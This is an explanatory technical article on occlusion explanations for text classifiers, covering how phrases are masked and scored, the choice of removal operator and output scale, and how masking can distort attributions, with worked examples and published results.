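# Occlusion explanations for text classifiers: masking phrases to find what drives a prediction, and where the method misleads

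## How an occlusion explanation is made

An occlusion explanation is a way to find which parts of a text a classifier's output depends on. Someone masks one phrase, runs the classifier on the remaining text and records how much the output changes. They repeat this for every phrase, then highlight the ones whose removal changed the output most. Occlusion is probably the simplest of several attribution methods, which give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output.

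A text classifier is a model that gives a text a score for each label in a fixed set. The labels might be "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, or "harmful" and "unharmful" for messages to a chatbot. Many current classifiers are fine-tuned language models. A developer starts with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words in a large body of text. The developer then trains it further on a smaller set of labeled texts.

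Before the network can process a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Common words usually stay whole, but rarer ones are often split. In *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, a course chapter from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the name "Sylvain" becomes four tokens: "S", "yl", "va" and "in". The network turns the tokens into a single list of numbers that represents the whole text. A last layer, the classification head, multiplies that list by learned weights to produce one number per label, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax keeps the labels in the same order, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

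Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline* runs a ready-made sentiment classifier on the sentence "I hate this so much!" and gets "negative" with a probability of 0.9995. The output doesn't show whether "hate", "so much" or the exclamation mark was responsible. An occlusion explanation is an attempt to find out without examining the classifier's internals.

### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

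Consider an invented classifier for film reviews. It has two labels. The logit for "negative" is always 0, and four rules give the logit for "positive":

- start at −1;
- add 3 if "superb" or "wonderful" (or both) is present;
- subtract 2 if "bad" is present;
- add 3 if "not" and "bad" are both present.

The review is "The plot is not bad. Superb acting, a wonderful cast." All the rules apply, so the logit is −1 + 3 − 2 + 3 = 3. The other logit is 0, so the softmax probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−logit)) = 0.953.

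A real fine-tuned classifier has millions of learned weights and no rules that anyone could write down like this. Knowing the invented classifier's rules in advance makes it possible to check what an explanation of it gets right.

### The procedure

1. Choose the label to explain. This is usually the one the classifier predicted, but a developer studying a mistake may prefer the correct one.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and record its output for that label.
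3. Cut the text into units. A unit is the stretch that goes under the mask as one piece: a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. The division of a text into units is its segmentation.
4. Mask one unit. A removal operator settles what happens in the gap, whether deletion, a placeholder or replacement words.
5. Run the classifier on the masked text and subtract the new output from the old one.
6. Put the unit back and do the same with the next.
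7. Rank the units by their scores and highlight the text accordingly.

In symbols, with *x* for the text, *u* for the unit and *f* for the output on the chosen label:

r(u) = f(x) − f(x without u)

Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, calls the result the relevance of the unit. "Leave-one-out score" is a more descriptive name. The score is positive if the unit raised the model's output for the label and negative if it lowered it. Highlighting tools commonly show positive and negative scores in different colours.

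We can apply deletion as the removal operator to the invented classifier. Deleting "not" leaves "The plot is bad. Superb acting, a wonderful cast." The last rule no longer applies, so the logit falls from 3 to −1 + 3 − 2 = 0, and the score of "not" is 3 − 0 = 3. No rule mentions "plot", so deleting it doesn't change the logit, and its score is 0.

Treating "not bad" as a single unit and deleting it leaves "The plot is. Superb acting, a wonderful cast." This removes two rules, one worth −2 and one worth +3. The logit is then −1 + 3 = 2, so the score of "not bad" is 3 − 2 = 1. The score of 3 for "not" alone is also correct, but it compares the review with one that calls the plot bad, while the score of 1 compares it with one that gives no opinion of the plot.

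### Where the method comes from

The subtraction is older than the models people now apply it to. Harbecke credits it to Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who in 2008 explained single predictions by comparing a classifier's output with and without a feature.

The word "occlusion" comes from computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Their photograph of a car shows why it is useful to measure the output as well as look inside the network. The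 strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did the same with words. They trained three recurrent networks, then the usual kind of text model, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences from film reviews, with sentiment labels) and erased one word at a time. The average score for "masterpiece", across the test sentences that contain it, was 104 in the most accurate network, 32 in the next and 3.3 in the least accurate. This suggests that the more accurate models depended more on words of praise and blame.

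The negative scores in that paper are arguably more useful than the positive ones. Li and colleagues scored the correct label rather than the predicted one, so a negative score marks a word that pushed the model away from the correct label. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat apart from one revelatory performance. "Bonehead" scored almost as low in a positive review that called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The researchers used lists of such words to sort the models' mistakes into kinds: sentiment words that only describe the story, words that the context reverses, ironic or hypothetical remarks ("I should be enjoying this"), and concessions. They also trained a second network to look for the smallest set of words whose removal would flip the label, because trying every combination is not feasible on longer texts.

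### Logits and probabilities can disagree

The formula leaves open which output *f* stands for, and the choice matters more than it may seem. Li and colleagues used neither logits nor plain probabilities. Their score is the relative change in the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If "positive" is the correct label for the invented review, deleting "not" takes this quantity from 0.0486 to 0.6931, and the increase is 13.3 times the starting value. Deleting "not bad" gives 1.6. (As printed, the formula would give helpful words negative scores. The paper's own tables have them positive, and these two figures follow the tables.)

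Scores on this scale can't go below −1, because erasing a misleading word can at best reduce the negative log-likelihood to zero, but they have no upper limit. The −0.90 for "revelatory" is therefore a large effect, close to the lowest possible score, even though it looks tiny beside the 104 for "masterpiece".

Logits and probabilities are the more common choices, and they diverge when the classifier is very confident. Deleting "not" lowers the invented classifier's logit from 3 to 0 and its probability from 0.953 to 0.5, a drop of 0.453. Suppose the first rule started at 3 instead of −1, so every logit for "positive" was 4 higher while "negative" stayed at 0. Deleting "not" would still lower the logit by 3, from 7 to 4, but the probability would fall only from 0.999 to 0.982.

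| Unit masked | Score in logits | Score in probability | Score in probability, logits for "positive" 4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 3 | 0.453 | 0.017 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 0.072 | 0.0016 |

This happens because the curve from logit to probability is steep around 0.5 and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that neither unit contributed much to the prediction, although the rules for "not" and "bad" have not changed.

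Another difference is that a label's probability depends on every label's logit, so it can change even when the label's own logit doesn't. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for making logits the default in *Interpreto*, an open-source library of explanation methods for language models. In a less simple classifier, where both logits can change, removing a phrase might leave the logit for "positive" at 3 but raise the logit for "negative" from 0 to 3. The phrase's score for "positive" would then be 0 in logits but 0.453 in probability, because the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.5.

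Probabilities still have some advantages over logits. They are what a user of the classifier gets, and any threshold for action is normally set on them. If a website publishes every review that is at least 90% likely to be positive, a fall from 0.999 to 0.982 makes no practical difference, and a small score reflects that. Probabilities also add up to 1 both before and after masking, so a unit's scores over all the labels must add up to zero, which Harbecke proposes as a requirement for explanations in general. Scores based on logits don't always meet this requirement. If masking a phrase lowers both logits by 2, each label gets a score of 2 even though the probabilities have not changed.

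With two labels, the difference between the logits avoids most of this trouble. It does not flatten out at high confidence, and shifts shared by both labels cancel out. (In the invented classifier, the difference is the logit for "positive", because the other logit is always 0.) Any explanation is hard to interpret unless its scale is stated. The *Occlusion* page in the Interpreto library's documentation lists logits, probabilities and log-probabilities as options. The default is logits, but the page's code example selects probabilities, so copying the example and keeping the default give different numbers for the same model.

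### From phrases to tokens

People choose phrases from the text, but the network receives tokens, so a program has to match the two. Modern tokenizers make this fairly easy because they record which characters each token came from. In the invented review, "not bad" runs from character 12 up to character 19, counting from zero. If the tokenizer keeps both words whole, their tokens cover characters 12 to 15 and 16 to 19, and the program masks those two tokens and leaves the full stop alone. To mask a word such as "Sylvain", it would have to mask all four pieces. Masking only "yl" would leave the rest of the name in the input, and the resulting score would be difficult to interpret.

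Tokenizers also add special tokens, typically one at the start of the text and one at the end. These don't correspond to any words and should never be masked. In many classifiers, the head uses the network's output at the opening token, so removing that token could change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the review. The text tools in Captum, Meta's open-source explanation library, have an option for listing tokens to skip.

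Captum's *Feature Ablation* is the same procedure. The user supplies a function that runs the model, the index of the label to explain, a replacement value, and a feature mask that assigns a whole number to each token. Tokens that share a number are replaced together and receive one common score, so the user can treat "not bad" as a unit by giving both tokens the same number. The replacement value defaults to 0, and it is worth checking which token that represents, since this depends on the tokenizer.

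*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Captum for models that generate text, in which users can write the text as a template with gaps and name the words or phrases that fill them. Interpreto offers tokens, words and sentences as units, with words as the default, and its documentation lists no option for phrases. The documentation does list rules for combining token scores into a score for a word or sentence, such as the mean, sum or maximum. Combining token scores can give a different result from masking the whole stretch at once, so getting a phrase's leave-one-out score requires running the model with the entire phrase missing.

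Two smaller precautions are easy to forget. One is turning off dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of the connections in many networks during training. If dropout is still active when someone computes an explanation, the scores vary slightly from run to run. The other is cutting long texts to the classifier's maximum length before masking. If a classifier accepts at most 512 tokens and cuts off the rest, deleting a phrase near the beginning can pull words from beyond the cut into range. The score then mixes the effect of removing the phrase with the effect of adding the new words.

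### What it costs, and who still uses it

An explanation takes one run per unit plus one for the full text. The invented review has ten words, so scoring it word by word takes eleven runs. A document of 200 words in ten sentences takes 201 runs by word but only eleven by sentence. The masked copies don't depend on each other's results, so a program can send several through the network together. This batching considerably shortens the wait on a graphics processor, though it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. By default, Captum processes one masked copy at a time and Interpreto uses a batch size of four. Poché and colleagues say the methods in their library typically need 10–100 forward passes (runs of the network) or 5–20 gradient computations, either of which takes seconds. Methods that mask many combinations of units, such as LIME and Shapley values, generally need more runs than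 occlusion.

Occlusion requires only the model's outputs, which is why Harbecke calls it a true black-box method. Miglani and colleagues likewise distinguish methods that alter the input from methods that use gradients, which require access to the model's weights. A person can therefore use occlusion to explain a classifier they can reach only over the internet, if the service returns a score. If it returns only the label, they can see which deletions change the label but cannot rank the others.

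Large general-purpose models have not replaced small classifiers, so all this still has practical use. In *Language Models for Text Classification*, Raschka (2026) reviewed a new and popular general-purpose classification service and judged that it would probably not beat a special-purpose classifier on quality, speed or price when the problem is narrow and well defined.

Safety filters for chatbots, which screen messages for harmful content, are a current example. In recent years developers have often built them from large language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a filter called LeanGuard without that step. It is a fine-tuned ModernBERT, a language model of 395 million parameters, with three heads that classify whether a request is harmful, whether a reply is harmful, and whether the chatbot complied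 or refused. LeanGuard reached an average F1 of 82.90 out of 100 on public benchmarks (F1 combines the share of true cases a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right). A reasoning filter about three times its size, trained on the same 127,465 examples, scored 82.05. LeanGuard needs only one run per message and uses roughly a hundredth of the computation.

An operator who uses the small filter instead of the reasoning filter loses the written reasoning, which at least looks like an explanation. Na's measurements suggest that this loss is smaller than it appears. When the reasoning filter regenerated its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A simple probe of the network's internal state could also detect the verdict near the start of the reasoning, with about the same confidence as at the end. Na concludes that the text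 mostly justifies a verdict the model has already reached, and suggests adding a low-compute explanation after the small filter's verdict, only when someone asks for an audit trail. Na does not name or test a method, but occlusion would use little enough compute. A message of 20 phrases takes 21 runs, which is about a fifth of the compute that the reasoning filter uses on every message by Na's estimate, and the operator would need those runs only for audited messages.

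## What takes the place of a masked phrase

When someone masks "not bad" in the invented review, the classifier still has to receive something in its place, and the removal operator determines what. Each operator produces a different text to compare with the original review, so the same phrase can get different scores from the same classifier.

| Removal operator | What the classifier receives | What the score compares the review with |
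|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is. Superb acting, …" | a shorter text without those words |
| Placeholder token | "The plot is ▢ ▢. Superb acting, …" | a text with an unreadable stretch |
| Blocked attention | the full review, but other tokens can't draw on "not bad" | the same text with the phrase hidden inside the network |
| Replacement words | "The plot is rather slow. Superb acting, …" and other versions | what writers usually put at that point |

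### Deletion and placeholders

Deleting a phrase avoids the need to choose a substitute, and it works on any classifier that accepts text. But the remaining text may be ungrammatical. Deleting "not" from the invented review leaves a fluent sentence, while deleting "plot" leaves "The is not bad". The invented classifier ignores grammar, but a real one might change its prediction because the sentence is broken, and the score would then reflect both the broken grammar and the missing word.

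Deleting a phrase also changes the position of every token after it, and language models use a token's position as well as its identity. Removing a two-token phrase, for example, moves all later tokens two places earlier.

Replacing each masked token with its own placeholder keeps the later words in their original positions. One option is the mask token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained to predict words hidden behind this token. Another is the unknown-word token, which stands for anything outside the model's vocabulary. A third is the padding token, which fills up short texts so that all the texts in a batch have the same length. In BERT's tokenizer the padding token is number 0, so Captum's default replacement value of 0 means padding there. A related option is to set the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network,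 to zeros.

Researchers disagree about using the mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls token replacement of this kind standard for text, but notes that every way of masking has some weakness. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, left the mask token out of their experiments because it does not appear during a classifier's fine-tuning. It appears constantly in pretraining, but only as a cue to guess a word, never in a text with a sentiment label. Even so, it was one of the two operators that lowered accuracy least when Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of them in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Models trained to predict the next word usually have no mask token, so a researcher has to pick some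 other token.

Placeholders can also reveal information about the masked phrase. If each token gets its own placeholder, the number of placeholders shows how many tokens are missing, and a longer row might hint at a rare name like "Sylvain". A single placeholder for the whole phrase hides its length but shifts the positions of later words, as deletion does.

Editing the characters of a text and then rerunning the tokenizer can also change how the neighbouring characters are split. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, measured this effect in models that read DNA. DNABERT-2's tokenizer merges strings of letters into longer tokens, much as tokenizers for English do. Han and Kim took 20 random sequences of 512 letters and replaced increasing numbers of letters with N. DNABERT-2's average token count rose from 111.5 to 142.3 with 20 letters masked,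 253.1 with 100 and 445.9 with 300. The count for HyenaDNA, which has one token per letter, stayed at 513.

Masking 4% of the letters gave DNABERT-2 28% more tokens, so any change in its output could come from the new segmentation as well as from the missing letters. Covering "Superb" with a row of X's carries a similar risk. Running the tokenizer once, on the original text, and then swapping tokens or embeddings avoids the problem.

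### Hiding the phrase inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which update each token's representation in every layer by mixing in information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes. Hase and colleagues proposed setting the weights for masked tokens to zero, so that they contribute nothing to other tokens' representations. This adds no replacement text and keeps the remaining tokens in their original positions, but the user must be able to control the network's attention, which a classifier accessed over the internet may not allow.

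*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reduces attention to a token instead of blocking it entirely. It multiplies the token's attention scores by 0.1 in all layers and heads (the parallel attention units within a layer), then measures how much worse the model predicts its original output. When a text generator continues "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries", the method identifies "burgers" as the word behind that prediction. However, the multiplication lowers only positive scores. Attention scores can be negative, and multiplying −4 by 0.1 gives −0.4, which increases the token's weight after the softmax.

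Deiseroth and colleagues reported better results for AtMan than for the leading gradient-based methods of the time, but a newer comparison is less favourable. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods find the answer to a question within a passage, using the language model Llama 3.1-8B. AtMan scored 0.315 out of 1, and a gradient-based method scored 0.565. Because the comparison tested whole methods on a generative model, it provides little evidence about how well blocking attention works as an operator for classifiers.

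The classification head also matters. Some heads average the network's output over all tokens instead of using only the first. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that a classifier with such a head did not give all labels equal probability even when the whole sequence was masked. If the head averages, it is worth checking whether the average still includes the masked positions.

### Likely words instead of a gap

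Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, object to both deletion and placeholders. They imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but it rates both "It's a ." and the version with an unknown-word token as negative. Removing almost any word from a positive review would break the grammar and flip the output, so even words without sentiment would get high scores. In a negative review, the output would stay negative whichever word was removed, so even "awful" could score close to zero. The scores would reflect only how the classifier responds to grammar, so they would not explain how it judges sentiment.

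Their alternative is OLM, short for occlusion with language modeling. A language model reads the text with one word hidden and gives a probability to every word that could fill the gap. For "masterpiece", likely candidates include "classic" and "failure". The program samples replacements according to these probabilities, runs the classifier on each version and averages the outputs:

f(x without u) ≈ Σ p(v | rest of x) · f(x with v in place of u)

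Here *v* ranges over the candidate replacements, and *p* is the language model's probability of each one. The score is f(x) minus this average, as before.

Suppose a language model fills the gap in "The plot is … bad" with "not" half the time and with "very" or "so" otherwise. The invented classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.953 when the model fills in "not" and 0.5 when it fills in another word. The average is 0.726, so the score of "not" is 0.226. Deletion gave a score of 0.453, twice as much.

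Harbecke and Alt tested OLM on three classifiers built from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and used BERT to generate 100 samples per word. For each sentence, they measured the correlation between OLM's scores and those from the simpler operators, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | OLM and deletion | OLM and unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.52 | 0.47 |
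| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The choice of operator changes explanations a great deal. The two simple operators don't agree especially well with each other either, and Harbecke reports correlations between them of 0.73, 0.64 and 0.35 on the same three tasks. These correlations can't show which explanations are better, and Harbecke and Alt accept that no general test for this exists.

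The figures for grammar may be low because a language model tends to repair faulty sentences but rarely damages correct ones. In "John paid me against the book", for example, it replaced "against" with "for". Harbecke found that the average word scored 0.275 in sentences the classifier confidently and correctly rejected, but only 0.038 in those it confidently and correctly accepted. Likely replacements are therefore a poor choice for a classifier meant to detect unlikely text.

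### Input marginalization

Kim and colleagues published much the same idea in the same year. Their method, input marginalization, uses the average above but goes through the candidates systematically instead of sampling them. The score is the fall in the label's log-odds, where log-odds means the base-2 logarithm of the label's probability divided by the total probability of all other labels. With two labels, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits times a constant.

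One of their examples is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing it with a padding token lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, a suspiciously large effect for punctuation. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gives 0.457. But BERT assigns "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it barely affects the average.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so trying each one as a replacement would take 30,522 runs per masked token. Kim and colleagues kept only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, which left 791 on average. The scores were almost identical to those from the full vocabulary (correlation 0.9999). Even so, explaining the ten-word invented review would take about 7,900 runs, compared with eleven for deletion.

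Input marginalization gave words that human annotators had marked as neutral an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 with padding. It also did better on a test that replaces the highest-scoring tokens one by one with words from BERT and tracks the label's probability. A faster fall in probability gives a smaller area under the curve, which indicates a better explanation by this measure. Over 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding.

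However, the scores now also depend on the model that proposes the replacements. When Kim and colleagues trained that model, BERT, further on film reviews and left the classifier unchanged, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321.

### When the language model restores the word

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reports a more basic problem. A good language model often puts the original word back, which leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The average output over the replacements therefore stays close to the original output.

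If the language model restores the word with probability *p*, an OLM score in probabilities equals (1 − *p*) times the difference that the other candidates make. In the invented review, "not" scored 0.226 when *p* was 0.5. If *p* were 0.9, it would score 0.045, although the classifier would depend on "not" just as much.

When BERT filled in masked words in real text, its first guess was the original word about 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in pairs of sentences and 65% in longer reading passages. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the probability of "hot" was 0.9997, so the word's occlusion score must be close to zero, however the classifier uses it.

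Pham and colleagues infer that a typical restored word can score at most 0.19, since the other candidates share only 19% of the probability. That limit holds when scores are differences in probability, but input marginalization uses log-odds, and with a confident classifier those scores can easily exceed it. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.81, for example, gives a score of almost 8. The objection is strongest for words that are almost certain to be restored, such as "hot".

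Their most direct test replaced the classification head's weights with random ones. An explanation of the classifier ought to change completely when the classifier does. On film reviews, 62% of tokens changed sign under input marginalization and 71% under deletion. On sentence pairs, the figures were 50% and 56%. These gaps are modest and vary widely between examples. The individual cases are more convincing. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero with all three sets of random weights.

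Pham and colleagues also argue that the original evaluation favored input marginalization because both the method and the test used BERT to replace words. They reran the comparison with deletion added as a method, then repeated it with a test that deletes the highest-scoring words instead of replacing them.

| Test (lower is better) | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT replaces the top words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
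| Film reviews, top words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT replaces the top words | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs, top words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the way the method does. (*ICE* (2026) found the same dependence, with the gap between deletion and retrieved text reversing between short and long texts.) To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues added tests such as agreement with human highlights, and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion. Its early advantage seems to have come largely from the choice of test.

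### What can be answered

Harbecke's thesis answers the objection about predictable words by arguing that if the context gives a word away, the word added very little information. This is a reasonable description of what the word adds for someone who has the rest of the text and knows English as well as BERT does, but the classifier may still depend on the word itself. A developer who wants to know whether a filter reacts to a particular term needs to see what happens when the term is absent, however easy it is to guess.

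A simple fix would be to exclude the original word from the candidates, which amounts to dividing the OLM score by 1 − *p*. Pham and colleagues considered this but noted that when the original word is nearly certain, the other candidates are all very unlikely, so the text becomes unnatural again. For example, in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT's second-ranked candidate for "stepping" is "rolling".

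Masking the whole phrase looks more promising. BERT can restore "hot" because "air balloons" is still there. If all three words are hidden, the rest of the sentence could also describe people preparing a plane or a rocket for takeoff. Pham and colleagues suggest that replacement might be more useful for phrases than for words, although they didn't test this. Their indirect evidence comes from LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time. Deleting that many lowered accuracy on film reviews by 16.4 percentage points, against 3.5 for one word, so replacement had more room to help. Replacing the words with BERT's suggestions improved LIME slightly but consistently in tests that retrain the classifier without the highlighted words. It did not bring LIME's highlights closer to those made by people.

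### Replacements for whole phrases

The average extends to phrases in principle. Kim and colleagues show how to calculate it for two tokens. BERT fills one gap, then fills the other with the first word in place, and the program multiplies the two probabilities. With 791 candidates for each gap, there are more than 600,000 combinations, so sampling is the only practical approach. Harbecke warns that the language model's errors are likely to accumulate over several words. His method also puts exactly one token in each gap, so another two-token phrase could replace "not bad", but "rather hard to follow" could not.

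A harder problem is that replacements often carry a sentiment of their own. In Harbecke's example, a classifier rated the review "good film, but very glum" positive with a probability of 0.98, and OLM gave "glum" a *positive* score, as if it were praise. In 26 of 100 samples, BERT had replaced "glum" with "bad", which made the prediction negative. "Dull" and "boring" also made it negative in another eight. The positive score means only that the classifier treated "glum" as less negative than many of the replacements.

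Whole phrases leave more room for this. Suppose a language model fills "The plot is …" with phrases that trigger no rule in 60% of samples, phrases such as "really bad" in 30%, and "not bad" in 10%. The invented classifier gives these probabilities of 0.881, 0.5 and 0.953, which average 0.774. The score of "not bad" is then 0.179, compared with 0.072 under deletion. Most of the increase comes from the samples that criticize the plot.

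Newer methods try to control what the replacements express. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a large language model write one fluent replacement text for each mask, with instructions to use either neutral wording or wording that pushes the text towards another label. This separates two comparisons that OLM averages together, but with only one sample per mask, the score depends heavily on the wording the model chooses. With any method, it helps to publish the replacements next to the scores. A reader who sees "bad" 26 times among the replacements for "glum" can work out why "glum" got a positive score.

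## How masking itself distorts the output

Most uses of occlusion assume that any change in the output comes from losing the masked phrase, not from the gap left in its place. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit. It replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with the mask token and states that this cancels the word's meaning without any out-of-distribution artifacts, which are changes in the output that occur because the input is unlike the model's training data.

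The assumption is doubtful for a classifier fine-tuned in the usual way. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels of whole texts, but it does nothing to control the outputs for texts with gaps. Pretraining helps only to a limited extent. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of tokens, and that fine-tuning on whole texts will probably erase what the model learned about the mask token.

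### A small penalty for every placeholder

Suppose every placeholder token lowers the invented classifier's logit for "positive" by 0.5, whichever word it replaces. This penalty is unintended and has nothing to do with the film. If each word of the review is one token, the scores in logits change as follows.

| Phrase masked | Placeholders | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
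| "The plot is" | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "not bad" | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| "Superb acting" | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "a wonderful cast" | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

"The plot is" triggers no rule, but it now ranks above "Superb acting" because it is one word longer. (The 0 for "Superb acting" without the penalty has a different cause, which is that "wonderful" satisfies the same rule.)

If every unit were a single token, the penalty would add 0.5 to all the scores without changing their order. When phrases differ in length, it raises the scores of longer ones more. Dividing each score by the number of tokens would make the penalty constant again, but each score would then be an average effect per token, so a long phrase with one decisive word would rank too low.

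The penalty also shifts the prediction toward "negative". The logit for "The plot is bad." is −3, so "negative" leads by 3. Masking "The plot is" lowers the logit to −4.5 and increases that lead to 4.5, so the phrase gets a score of −1.5 for "negative". The same three neutral words therefore look like praise in both reviews.

In a real classifier, the effect of a placeholder probably varies with its position and the words around it, so there is no fixed amount to subtract. A simple test for the problem is to add placeholders without removing any words. Adding three after the complete review would lower the invented classifier's logit from 3 to 1.5, even though no words are missing.

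### Confident predictions from a few leftover words

Unfamiliar inputs can also hide a word's importance. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

They tried this on questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether the second follows from the first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving an average of 2.3 words per question in both question tasks and 1.5 words per second sentence. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only "did" was left, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

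People could not answer reliably from the shortened inputs. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. When they had to choose between a shortened input and one with words removed at random, they chose each about equally often.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for confident answers to ordinary inputs, but not for becoming less certain when an input stops making sense. In one example, a paragraph says where two football teams practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", no one could tell which team the question is about, but removing the word raised the model's confidence in where the answer begins from 0.90 to 0.92. A leave-one-out explanation would therefore not highlight "Broncos".

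Feng and colleagues consider this a failure of the model rather than the explanation, since the model does give the same answer without the word. But the model may still use "Broncos" when the word is present. Replacing it with "Panthers", the other team, might well have changed the answer.

The scores were also unstable. In a question about a free commercial, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after only the lowest-ranked word was removed.

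These experiments probably overstate the risk for ordinary occlusion. The procedure finds extreme cases because it searches for words that preserve the prediction, while an occlusion explanation removes only one phrase. The models also predate the transformers now common in text classification. Feng and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate the problem by further training the models to make less confident predictions on the shortened inputs. The average length of shortened questions about a paragraph rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall. On the other two tasks, the increase was less than one word.

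### How a random seed gets into an explanation

A common objection to masking is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was removed or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues think the case against unfamiliar inputs needs a stronger argument. They say that for a single trained model, the cause is clearly the replacement of the words. A different model, trained on masked texts, might have reacted differently.

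Hase and colleagues argue that a reader takes a highlight to reflect what the model learned from its data about which words count as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, however, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the designer's settings, so the explanation conveys something other than what the reader thinks it does. They call this mismatch "social misalignment".

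They illustrate this with a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so each word's score is its probability of being positive minus the probability the model gives that token. No training example taught the model what the token's probability should be. Suppose one training run gives it a 0.5 probability of being positive, and another, with a different random seed, gives it 0.9. If both models give "superb" a probability of 0.98, its score is 0.48 in the first and 0.08 in the second. The two models have learned the same thing about "superb", but their explanations are very different.

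Hase and colleagues tested which ways of removing tokens create the least familiar inputs. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and on sentence pairs, with ten seeds each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and used accuracy as a proxy for familiarity. On film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

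Replacing masked words with likely alternatives often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best operator, which is surprising because the replacements are meant to keep the text looking normal. Accuracy may be a poor measure here, because the new words can change the sentiment, and a classifier that correctly classifies the new text will then miss the original label.

Hase and colleagues propose fixing this by training on masked inputs. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. With BERT on sentence pairs, this raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between masking operators. It also lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this completely removes the influence of the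 random seed, only that the training data now also affects how the model treats masked tokens.

### Measuring missingness bias

The term for this distortion, "missingness bias", comes from computer vision. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use it for a systematic shift in predictions caused by the masking itself rather than by the loss of the masked content. When they blacked out half of each photograph in small squares, a standard image classifier predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton" far too often. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. LIME's explanations of this classifier were no better than random ones in a test that removes the top-ranked regions.

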